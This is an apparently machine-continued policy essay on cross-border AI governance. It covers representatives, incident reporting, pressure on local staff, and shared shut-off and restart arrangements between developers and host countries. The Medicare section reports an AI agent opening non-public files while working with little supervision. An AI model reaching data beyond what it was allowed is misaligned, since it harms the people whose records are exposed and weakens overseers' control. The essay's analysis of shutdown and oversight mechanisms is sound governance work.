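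The representative also depends on what the developer can see. For a high-risk system, it must give the authorities automatically generated logs on request, but only those under the provider's control. If a local operator holds the logs, as the American government does for Claude Gov, the representative may have nothing to hand over. The authorities would then have to ask the operator, which is no great loss to them, but appointing a representative does not restore the access to information that the developer lost by handing over operation.

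Vietnam's law comes closer to requiring technical control, but it places the duty on companies. After a serious incident, developers and providers must urgently repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, which can also request a suspension or recall. The law defines a provider as the company that offers a system under its own name. If a Vietnamese company puts its brand on a foreign model, the foreign company that trained the model is only a developer. It then seems to need no contact point in Vietnam but still has a duty to suspend or recall.

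A foreign developer may be unable to fulfil that duty if the Vietnamese company runs a disconnected copy. The law contains no explicit exception for this, although a court or ministry might accept that the developer did everything it could. To be able to comply, the developer would need to build in a shut-off before delivery or have a contract that obliges the Vietnamese company to act on a recall.

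The Korean ministry has also moved responsibility towards developers. According to Park, its guidelines largely exclude companies that only use AI in their business, and place the users' duties on companies that develop or resell it. One of these duties is human oversight of high-impact systems. Park thinks developers should have this duty where physical safety is at stake, so that they can act in an emergency, and users should have it where a person is deciding about someone's rights. This division makes technical sense, because a developer can recognise a fault that affects every copy of its driving software, while an employer is better placed to reconsider a job application. But a developer can act in an emergency only if it has a working connection to the system and permission to intervene.

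None of these laws prevents a developer from giving its representative more power. For example, it could let a trusted employee in Seoul suspend the service throughout Korea. That would make sense if the employee could recognise a local emergency sooner than headquarters.

### The Medicare incident

A local contact may do little to help detect incidents, as one involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

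Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. A representative with the duties described above would have had no telemetry, so it could not have discovered the access itself. If someone in Australia had noticed odd activity in June and reported it to a known contact, the contact could have passed the report to OpenAI's engineers. But that person would first have had to recognize that the activity came from an OpenAI agent, which may look like any other visitor to a website.

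The remaining delay of 10 to 40 days is easier to shorten. OpenAI presumably spent some of this time working out what the agent had opened. If headquarters had told a local representative about the incident, the representative could have delivered an early warning while that work continued.

A reporting deadline would probably have done more. Vietnam's Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, requires providers to report serious incidents, including significant privacy violations, within 72 hours, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). If a similar rule had applied in Australia, counting from when OpenAI learned of the access, the government would have known seven to 37 days sooner, but the total delay would still have been at least 47 days.

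| Part of the delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI, or a report from whoever ran the files' servers |
| From the discovery to the notice | 10 to 40 days | A fixed deadline, or a representative whom headquarters informed at once |

The incident also shows a gap in rules that depend on where a company offers a product. An agent running on a server in one country can open files in another country where nobody has bought it. Vietnam's contact-point rule covers only high-risk systems provided in Vietnam, so it would not apply to an agent that only visited a Vietnamese website. The EU's rule is broader in this respect, because once a developer has a general-purpose model on the EU market, the authorities can contact its representative about compliance with the act, wherever a particular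 agent is running.

### Pressure on people in the host country

A host government can use a local employee to pressure the developer even if the employee has no access to the system. Officials might threaten to prosecute the employee unless the company hands over a user's prompts, and staff at headquarters, who can retrieve them, may comply to protect their colleague. Every local-presence rule that requires a named person therefore carries some of this risk. The risk is small where courts are independent and penalties are modest, and much greater where officials can detain someone before they have a charge.

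EU and Korean law divide the legal risk between developer and representative differently. In the EU, the authorities can fine the representative as well as the developer. In Korea, according to the legal publisher Chambers, the law treats a representative's violations as the foreign company's own. This gives the Korean authorities less reason to pursue the representative.

Anthropic seems to have kept its exposure in Korea low. Son reported that the company named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and designated a legal executive at its American headquarters to fill the role. Someone at headquarters is harder for Korean officials to pressure and closer to the people who can change the model. But when offices open at nine in Seoul, it is late afternoon the previous day in San Francisco, so an urgent question might wait overnight unless the company has someone on call.

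Korean privacy law leaves companies less choice. A revision in effect since October 2025 requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary as its privacy representative. The privacy regulator recommended the change to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and OpenAI updated its policy on 1 April 2026, a day before the deadline. The same company can therefore have one representative that the law requires to be in Korea and another whose location it can partly decide.

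Where official pressure on local staff is a serious concern, the developer should be careful about which powers it gives them. The power to stop the whole service in the country is fairly safe to share. If officials force an employee to use it, the outage is obvious, and headquarters can restore the service once it understands what happened. The power to change the model, read prompts or close individual accounts is riskier, because officials could force an employee to use it against a journalist without anyone else finding out. Requiring someone at headquarters to approve those actions would protect both the users and the employee, who could truthfully say they cannot act alone.

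This arrangement can slow the response to an emergency. If an attacker is using a single account for a cyberattack, the local employee would have to wake someone abroad before closing it. Letting the employee impose a temporary block, which expires after a few hours unless headquarters confirms it, would mostly solve this problem.

### Relying on local people for information

Local people also decide much of what a developer hears about its system. A legal representative mostly passes information from the developer to the government, so the developer depends on its own employees, partners and customers to tell it about the system, particularly when it cannot read the logs.

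Vietnam's law requires users of a high-risk AI system to report incidents to the company that deploys it. That company must record and report them and cooperate with the provider on repairs. A report may pass from the user to the deploying company, then to the provider whose name is on the product, and finally to the foreign developer. If users report 80% of the incidents they should, and the deploying company and the provider each pass on 80% of the reports they receive, the developer learns of only about 51% of those incidents. The fault in the earlier example, which took 20 days to recognise in one country's log, would take about 39 days to recognise from such reports.

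The deploying company may not want to tell the developer everything about an incident. Under the Vietnamese law, it must compensate people harmed by a high-risk system even if it followed all the rules, and it can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this. Such an agreement gives the company a financial reason to report the incident in detail, when it might otherwise gain nothing and create evidence against itself. A foreign developer that wants honest information could therefore offer to share the cost of incidents that its partner reports promptly, although it would accept a liability that the law does not impose on it.

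A developer's own employees can have this problem too. The person who knows a ministry best may be the salesperson whose bonus depends on renewing its contract. Headquarters needs some independent information to judge that person's account, and it is often not allowed to read the prompts. Even basic billing records can help. If a customer says it uses the system to translate letters during office hours, but its computing bill triples and most of the activity happens at night, the developer should ask why. On a disconnected system, the developer may not receive even those records.

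Sending an auditor from another country is a more thorough check, if the host country and the customer allow it. The auditor would need permission to see enough of the system to test local staff's reports, and to take a description of any fault out of the country.

### Who may touch the system

Some rules go beyond requiring a contact and restrict who can work on the system. Vietnam considered such a rule in the science ministry's February draft of Decree 142, which included a local-operations requirement for foreign AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The prime minister signed the decree on 30 April without it. Foreign companies must still have a contact or representative, but the law lets them operate the systems from outside Vietnam.

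A host country's staffing rules can conflict with rules in the developer's home country. The American directive of June 2026, for example, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a host country had required its own citizens to operate either model, nobody could lawfully have done so, except perhaps people with both nationalities. Even a less severe conflict could leave a developer with very few people who are allowed to install an urgent fix, and all of them might be unavailable when it is needed.

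A common compromise is to let foreign engineers work under the supervision of a local employee, who watches the session or types the commands for them. The developer's engineers can still correct the system, and the host country has someone who can end the session. However, a supervisor who does not understand the commands can confirm who gave them but not whether they were safe.

TikTok's American joint venture may have a similar arrangement. If the former employee is right that ByteDance staff help with its data searches, the person with access to the data is American, but ByteDance still has some of the knowledge needed to decide what the search should do. The arrangement could satisfy a rule about who has access but still be a rather weak check on the foreign developer.

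The supervisor's skill makes a large difference. Suppose foreign engineers enter 1,000 commands a week and one in 10,000 is harmful, whether by mistake or on purpose, which is about five a year. A skilled supervisor who recognises half of the harmful commands would stop two or three a year. One who recognises one in 20 would stop about one every four years, while adding the same delay to every session. Someone who can recognise half is probably an experienced engineer, who could earn more in other jobs than by supervising sessions.

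A safer method is to avoid live commands where possible. The developer can write the fix as a short program and test it on a copy of the system. The local engineers then have time to read it, and to ask a colleague about anything they don't understand, before running it themselves. This works less well during an outage, when nobody yet knows what is wrong and each command depends on the result of the last one.

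A driverless car that can't find a way past a fallen tree may send a request for help to a person in a control room, who could be in another country. If that person only gives advice, distance matters little. A signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel 12,000 kilometres and back through optical fibre, far less time than the person needs to look at the picture. The delay matters more if the person steers the car directly, because a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.7 metres in that time, even before equipment delays. Safety is therefore a good reason to require direct remote drivers to be nearby, but a similar rule for advisers needs another justification, such as knowledge of local road signs or the ability to hold someone responsible after a crash.

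Keeping advisers in each country also costs more. Suppose a developer operates in ten countries, and an average of four cars in each country need help at any moment, at random and independently. To have enough advisers 99% of the time, it needs nine on duty in each country, or 90 in total. A single control room for all ten countries would need about 55. The developer would still control the cars under either arrangement, as long as it employs the advisers and can see what they tell the cars to do. If the host country required a local firm to employ them, the developer would need access to the firm's records to find out whether an accident began with its software or with the advice.

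## The case for local control and ways to share it

A host country that depends on a foreign AI system may want to be able to keep it running when someone abroad wants it shut down, and to shut it down when the developer won't. The developer can still shut the system down if a local party can also do so, but not if the local party can keep it running against the developer's wishes.

### The fear of a foreign switch

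President Emmanuel Macron of France argued for protection from a foreign shutdown at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, five days after the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he objected that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said that power would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the risks of the most advanced models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

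Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

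A host country can do little to prevent such an order, because the cause may have nothing to do with that country. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out that British users can lose access even if the United States is not hostile to Britain. A legal or political dispute within the United States is enough, and Anthropic had been in one with the Trump administration for months. The order was an unpublished letter, so foreign customers had no draft to comment on and no transition period.

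Mondaq argues that American restrictions arrive fast and go away slowly. Its examples support the first claim better than the second. The Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and Fable 5 came back in less than three weeks. But nobody could have known on 12 June that the outage would be short.

Anthropic could reply that it didn't want the models switched off either, and that a local operator would have made a difference only if it had its own copy of the weights. A French firm reselling access to Anthropic's servers would have lost the model the same evening. With its own copy, the firm could have ignored the order, but it could also have ignored a justified recall.

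A second supplier gives some of the same protection without this problem. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew that lesson from the order, saying it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so many customers could switch to one, though the same government could have ordered its removal. Chinese models with published weights cannot be switched off from the United States. Mondaq reports that American government evaluators judged one of them, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older, but warns that Chinese models bring their own legal risks.

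Using a slightly older model for three weeks is acceptable for a translation service, but it may not be for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest one. At the summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the related argument that democratic countries must have access to models that can secure their critical infrastructure, according to his office's website (PMIndia, 2026).

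The leaders at Evian mostly asked for access, not local operation. The other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the US Commerce Department's order, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). But The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes European leaders lobbying for recognition as "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron discussed the idea with the companies' executives. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the order. If such exemptions become common, the developer's home country may be the one that insists on a local partner, and it will want to choose the partner.

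### When the developer is slow, unwilling or at fault

A host country may also need to stop a system that its developer wants to keep running. The developer may be slow to find a fault or may deny it. Sometimes the developer's own system causes the harm, as in the Medicare incident, which OpenAI reported to the Australian government after 84 days.

A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours in June to work with them before they turned to export controls, Bracy reports. Anthropic replied that one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify a recall, and that less capable models could do the same things. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Whoever was right, the government got its way that evening because Anthropic was within its jurisdiction. If there had been nobody in France to give an order to,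 a French regulator with the same worry would have had to persuade people in San Francisco or tell French networks to block the service.

A developer could object that the dispute shows how easily a government can stop the wrong thing, because the developer sees evidence from many countries while officials may act on one alarming demonstration. This is a good reason to make stops easy to reverse, but a weak reason to leave the host country without a way to stop a system. A company that would have to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people is not a neutral judge of whether the recall is necessary.

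Local people may also notice harm before the developer does. In the earlier example of a misread tenancy law, a reader who knew the law recognised the fault after three cases, while a stranger needed ten. A nurse who sees a wrong drug dose can report it in her own language to someone she has met. And a person in the building can cut the power even if the network is down or the software doesn't respond to a shutdown command.

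But none of this requires a local firm to run the service. The developer could employ investigators in the country, take complaints directly from the public and give the authorities a key to the server room. It would still find faults that occur everywhere faster through its own pooled records. Nobody knows how often local people notice harm first, so this part of the host country's case is plausible but unproven.

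### The arithmetic of a shared shut-off

Suppose that in an emergency the developer succeeds in stopping the system with probability 0.95 and the local operator with probability 0.90. Success here includes noticing the danger, agreeing that it justifies a stop and having a switch that works. If the two fail independently and either may stop the system, a stop fails only when both fail:

1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.995

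If both must act, the probability of stopping the system is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Out of 1,000 emergencies, five would continue if either may stop the system, and 145 would continue if both must act, which is more than if only one of them had the switch.

The failures may not be independent, though. One network outage could cut off both parties, one faulty update could disable both their stop commands, or both might trust the same reassuring test report. Suppose such a shared cause defeats both parties in 2% of emergencies, while each party's overall chance of success stays the same. The probability that at least one of them can stop the system falls to about 0.978, so emergencies that nobody stops become more than four times as common. If the operator fails whenever the developer does, adding the operator gains nothing.

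| Who must act | Independent failures | Shared cause in 2% of emergencies | Operator fails whenever the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Operator alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Either | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.90 |

A host-country operator may be a better backup than a second American company because its network, government and commercial interests differ from the developer's. It is therefore more likely to succeed in cases where the developer fails.

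Letting either of two parties stop the system also leads to more mistaken and political stops. Suppose the developer stops the system without good reason once in 20 years, perhaps on its home government's orders, and the operator does so once in ten years. If either can act alone, the country gets about one unnecessary stop every seven years. If both must agree, it gets almost none, unless both respond to the same false alarm.

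Whether the extra stops are worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If real emergencies happen once in 20 years, letting either party act, rather than requiring both, prevents 0.05 × (0.995 − 0.855) = 0.007 missed emergencies a year but adds 0.15 unnecessary stops a year. For that to be worthwhile, a missed emergency would have to be at least 21 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. This is probably true for a model that can help people attack power grids, but it isn't for software that sorts a ministry's post.

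An operator's off switch should stop the system only in that operator's country. If ten operators could each stop it worldwide, and each did so without good reason once every ten years, everyone would lose the system about once a year.

Letting either party stop the system doesn't answer Macron's complaint, because an order from Washington would still shut it down. France would only gain the ability to shut it down too. Requiring both parties to agree to a shutdown would have let France keep Fable 5 in June, if a French operator had been running a copy. Based on the numbers above, it would also leave about one in seven dangerous faults unstopped.

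### Ways to share control

One compromise lets either the developer or the local operator stop the system but requires both to agree before it restarts. Each holds a digital key, and the software starts only with both signatures. An operator under pressure from a ministry then can't restart a dangerous model that the developer has stopped. The drawback for the host country is that the developer, or the developer's home government, can keep the system off indefinitely. The developer also takes a risk, since the operator could withhold its signature to get a lower price. A deadline would help both sides. If they still disagreed after seven days, for example, a reviewer they had chosen in advance could decide, although a developer under a government order might be unable to comply with the decision.

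Gemini on the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, which customers choose to buy, already works in nearly this way. The customer can switch off its own machines, Google can presumably let its security check lapse, and neither can restart the model if the other refuses.

The host country and the developer could also agree on safety telemetry that contains no personal data. Software in the country would send the developer a fixed list of fields, such as the model version and the type, severity and time of the fault, and a local inspector would check that it sent nothing else. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing comes close, since OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, but OpenAI designed it for commercial customers, without a host government's involvement. The developer would have to build the reporting software and do without the context that full conversations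 provide. The host country would have to pay for the inspection and accept that even an alert can reveal sensitive information. Releasing reports only in groups of five or more could reduce that risk, but a fault that appears every second day would take ten days on average to produce its first report, so severe faults would need an exception.

A regulator can approve emergency fixes before anyone needs them. For each version, the developer would prepare a short list of measures, such as switching off a feature, making a filter stricter or returning to the last approved version. The regulator would test these measures, and the operator could then apply them without asking. In the earlier example, this would cut the time for a fix from 35 days to the three needed for installation and confirmation. However, the regulator would have to do this work for emergencies that may never happen, and repeat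 it when the model changes. The developer would have to reveal how its safeguards work and keep every fallback in working order. A fix that requires retraining would still have to wait for approval, although switching off the affected feature might limit the harm in the meantime. Google Cloud Dedicated offers one such measure by letting its local partner reverse Google's changes, but this is built into the product and is not part of a list that a regulator has approved.

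Licences that expire unless the developer renews them let it shut a model off, but only slowly, which protects the host country. Suppose a ministry had been running its own copy of Fable 5 in June on a 90-day licence, and the American order had forbidden only renewals. The outage lasted at most 19 days, so the chance of the licence coming up for renewal during it would have been about 19 in 90, and roughly four in five such ministries would have kept the model throughout. In a real emergency, however, the same licence could leave a dangerous copy running for weeks. The host country also has to trust the developer to keep renewing, and the developer has to make the expiry hard to bypass. Microsoft's 30-day certificates for groups of Azure Local servers can have a similar effect, although Microsoft doesn't present them as a way to share control.

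Hardware can prove to both sides which software is running. A chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The developer can compare this fingerprint with that of the approved version to detect whether an operator has removed a safeguard or gone back to an old model. The host country can use the same check to confirm that the developer has not replaced the software the country's inspectors approved. But a correct fingerprint does not show whether the version is safe or how people use it. The host country also becomes dependent on the chipmaker, as Google's customers depend on Intel, and the developer has to supply a new fingerprint with every update.

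Some secure hardware shuts the supplier out. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its staff have no way to read customers' work on its Nitro servers, and that the security firm NCC Group confirmed this in a review of the design. This protects customers' secrets, but it also prevents the supplier's staff from opening a conversation to investigate a fault.

Joint shutdown drills would show whether the other arrangements work. Shut-offs tend to break without anyone noticing, for example when a key expires or the person on the emergency contact list changes jobs. If this happens once every ten years on average, a shut-off that goes untested for ten years has a 63% chance of being broken. With yearly drills and a repair after each failure, it would be broken about 5% of the time, and with quarterly drills about 1%. The host country loses service during the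 drill, though the parties can limit this by stopping one group of servers at night. The developer has to keep staff on call and risks an embarrassing result. Neither Google's continuity pledge nor Microsoft's mentions drills.

A drill with a realistic order before June might have revealed that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, and might have given the company time to build a way to do it.

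### What the cloud companies have promised

American cloud companies have voluntarily made promises about continuity to reassure European customers. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) promised to contest any government's order to suspend its cloud in Europe, in court if necessary, and to make this promise binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If a court still required a suspension, European partners would take over. Microsoft would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them.

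Google's pledge to contest suspension orders is similar but less detailed. Gupta and Haridas write that if Google can no longer run its cloud, it will arrange for a qualified third party to do so where possible. Google will also let qualified local companies use its code to offer its services in their territory.

Amazon has promised less about government orders and more about independence. The contract for its European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS (2025) published in December, describes a service designed to run "independently and indefinitely" without infrastructure outside the EU. AWS must give 12 months' notice before closing a region, unless the law requires it to close sooner. The contract commits AWS to challenge orders for customers' data that conflict with EU law, but not orders to suspend the service.

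| | Google | Microsoft | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a suspension order | Object by all available legal avenues | Contest it, in court if necessary | No specific promise |
| Who would keep the service running | A qualified third party | European partners | AWS's own staff in the EU |
| Access to the code | Qualified local companies may use it | Copies in Switzerland for the partners | Authorised EU-resident staff have a copy |

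The AWS staff's copy of the code, which The Stack describes, would help them maintain the service if they lost contact with the United States. But their employer has an American owner. When the service launched, InfoQ (2026) quoted a commenter, Sebastian Vogelsang, who asked what would stop Amazon or the US government from disabling it through licences, updates or control software. AWS says nobody outside the EU has operational control. The service's advisory board must act in the European company's interest, but three of the five members named at the launch were Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German part of the service, which gives some idea of what a separate cloud costs.

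A promise to go to court may not prevent an outage. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court blocked parts of the action on 26 March, Mondaq reports. Four weeks is quick for a lawsuit, but a hospital can't wait that long for its software. As Microsoft worded its pledge, its partners would step in only after a court had required a suspension, whereas the order of June 2026 came in a letter from a government department.

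These promises also cover cloud services, but a model offered through them may belong to another company. The Swiss copy of Microsoft's code would let a partner run Azure, but Microsoft doesn't say that the copy includes the weights of OpenAI's models or any other company's. In June, the two Anthropic models became unavailable on Amazon's cloud, while the rest of the service kept working.

A developer that made the same promise about its model would commit to resisting its own government's order and to helping someone else run the model. Neither Google's pledge nor Microsoft's distinguishes a political order from one that responds to a real danger. This hardly matters for ordinary cloud storage, because few people outside the customer's organisation are at risk if the service keeps running. A model developer would need an exception for dangerous faults, and the host country would want someone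 other than the developer to decide when the exception applied.

### Duties that assume access

European law will require some developers to act on faults that they may be unable to see or reach. Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and must also inform the organisations that use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. The duty starts with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

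As in Vietnam's law, the provider is the company whose name is on the system. A local operator that sells the service under its own brand is therefore probably the provider, and it has the machines it needs to carry out the duty. The duty is harder to carry out when the developer's name is on a system that somebody else runs.

Such a developer could do some of what Article 20 requires. It can withdraw the system from sale and send out a correction by itself. But it can disable a running copy only with the operator's help or a shut-off it built in beforehand, and a recall also depends on the operator. If a European employer ran a hiring system on the terms of Claude Gov, the developer could send a warning and a new version, but would then have to wait for the employer to act. The words "as appropriate" may excuse the developer from impossible measures, although a court could decide that a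 company should not have sold a high-risk system it had no way to stop.

The duty may also never arise if the developer lacks access. A developer that receives no logs or complaints has little reason to think anything is wrong, so it can do nothing about a continuing fault and still comply with Article 20.

Article 73 of the Act, on reporting serious incidents, has a similar weakness. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a copy of the official text, the provider must tell the authorities as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the harm, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The text refers to when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, the deployer being the organisation that uses the system.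 If the deployer's knowledge can start the 15-day period, a developer that hears of the incident ten days later has only five days to report it. The law firm Freshfields, summarising guidance from the European Commission, counts the days from when the provider itself becomes aware. That gives the developer more time, but the authorities might wait much longer for its report.

The draft guidance, which the European Commission put out for consultation on its *AI Act* (2025) page, covers cases where nobody can reach the developer. Freshfields explains that if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, and that the authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report. This suits disconnected systems fairly well, because the authorities can give orders to the people on site. But the developer may still not hear about a fault that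 also affects its customers in other countries.

A voluntary EU code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and take corrective action. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that they must report the details "to the best of the provider’s knowledge", so a developer with no access could honestly submit a nearly empty report.

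A developer that wants to do more than comply with the letter of the rules will have to get the access it lacks by contract. The operator could agree to report serious incidents within 24 hours, stop the system when the developer gives specific safety reasons, and send proof that the system has stopped. The 24-hour limit would leave the developer one of its two days to investigate and report an infrastructure incident.
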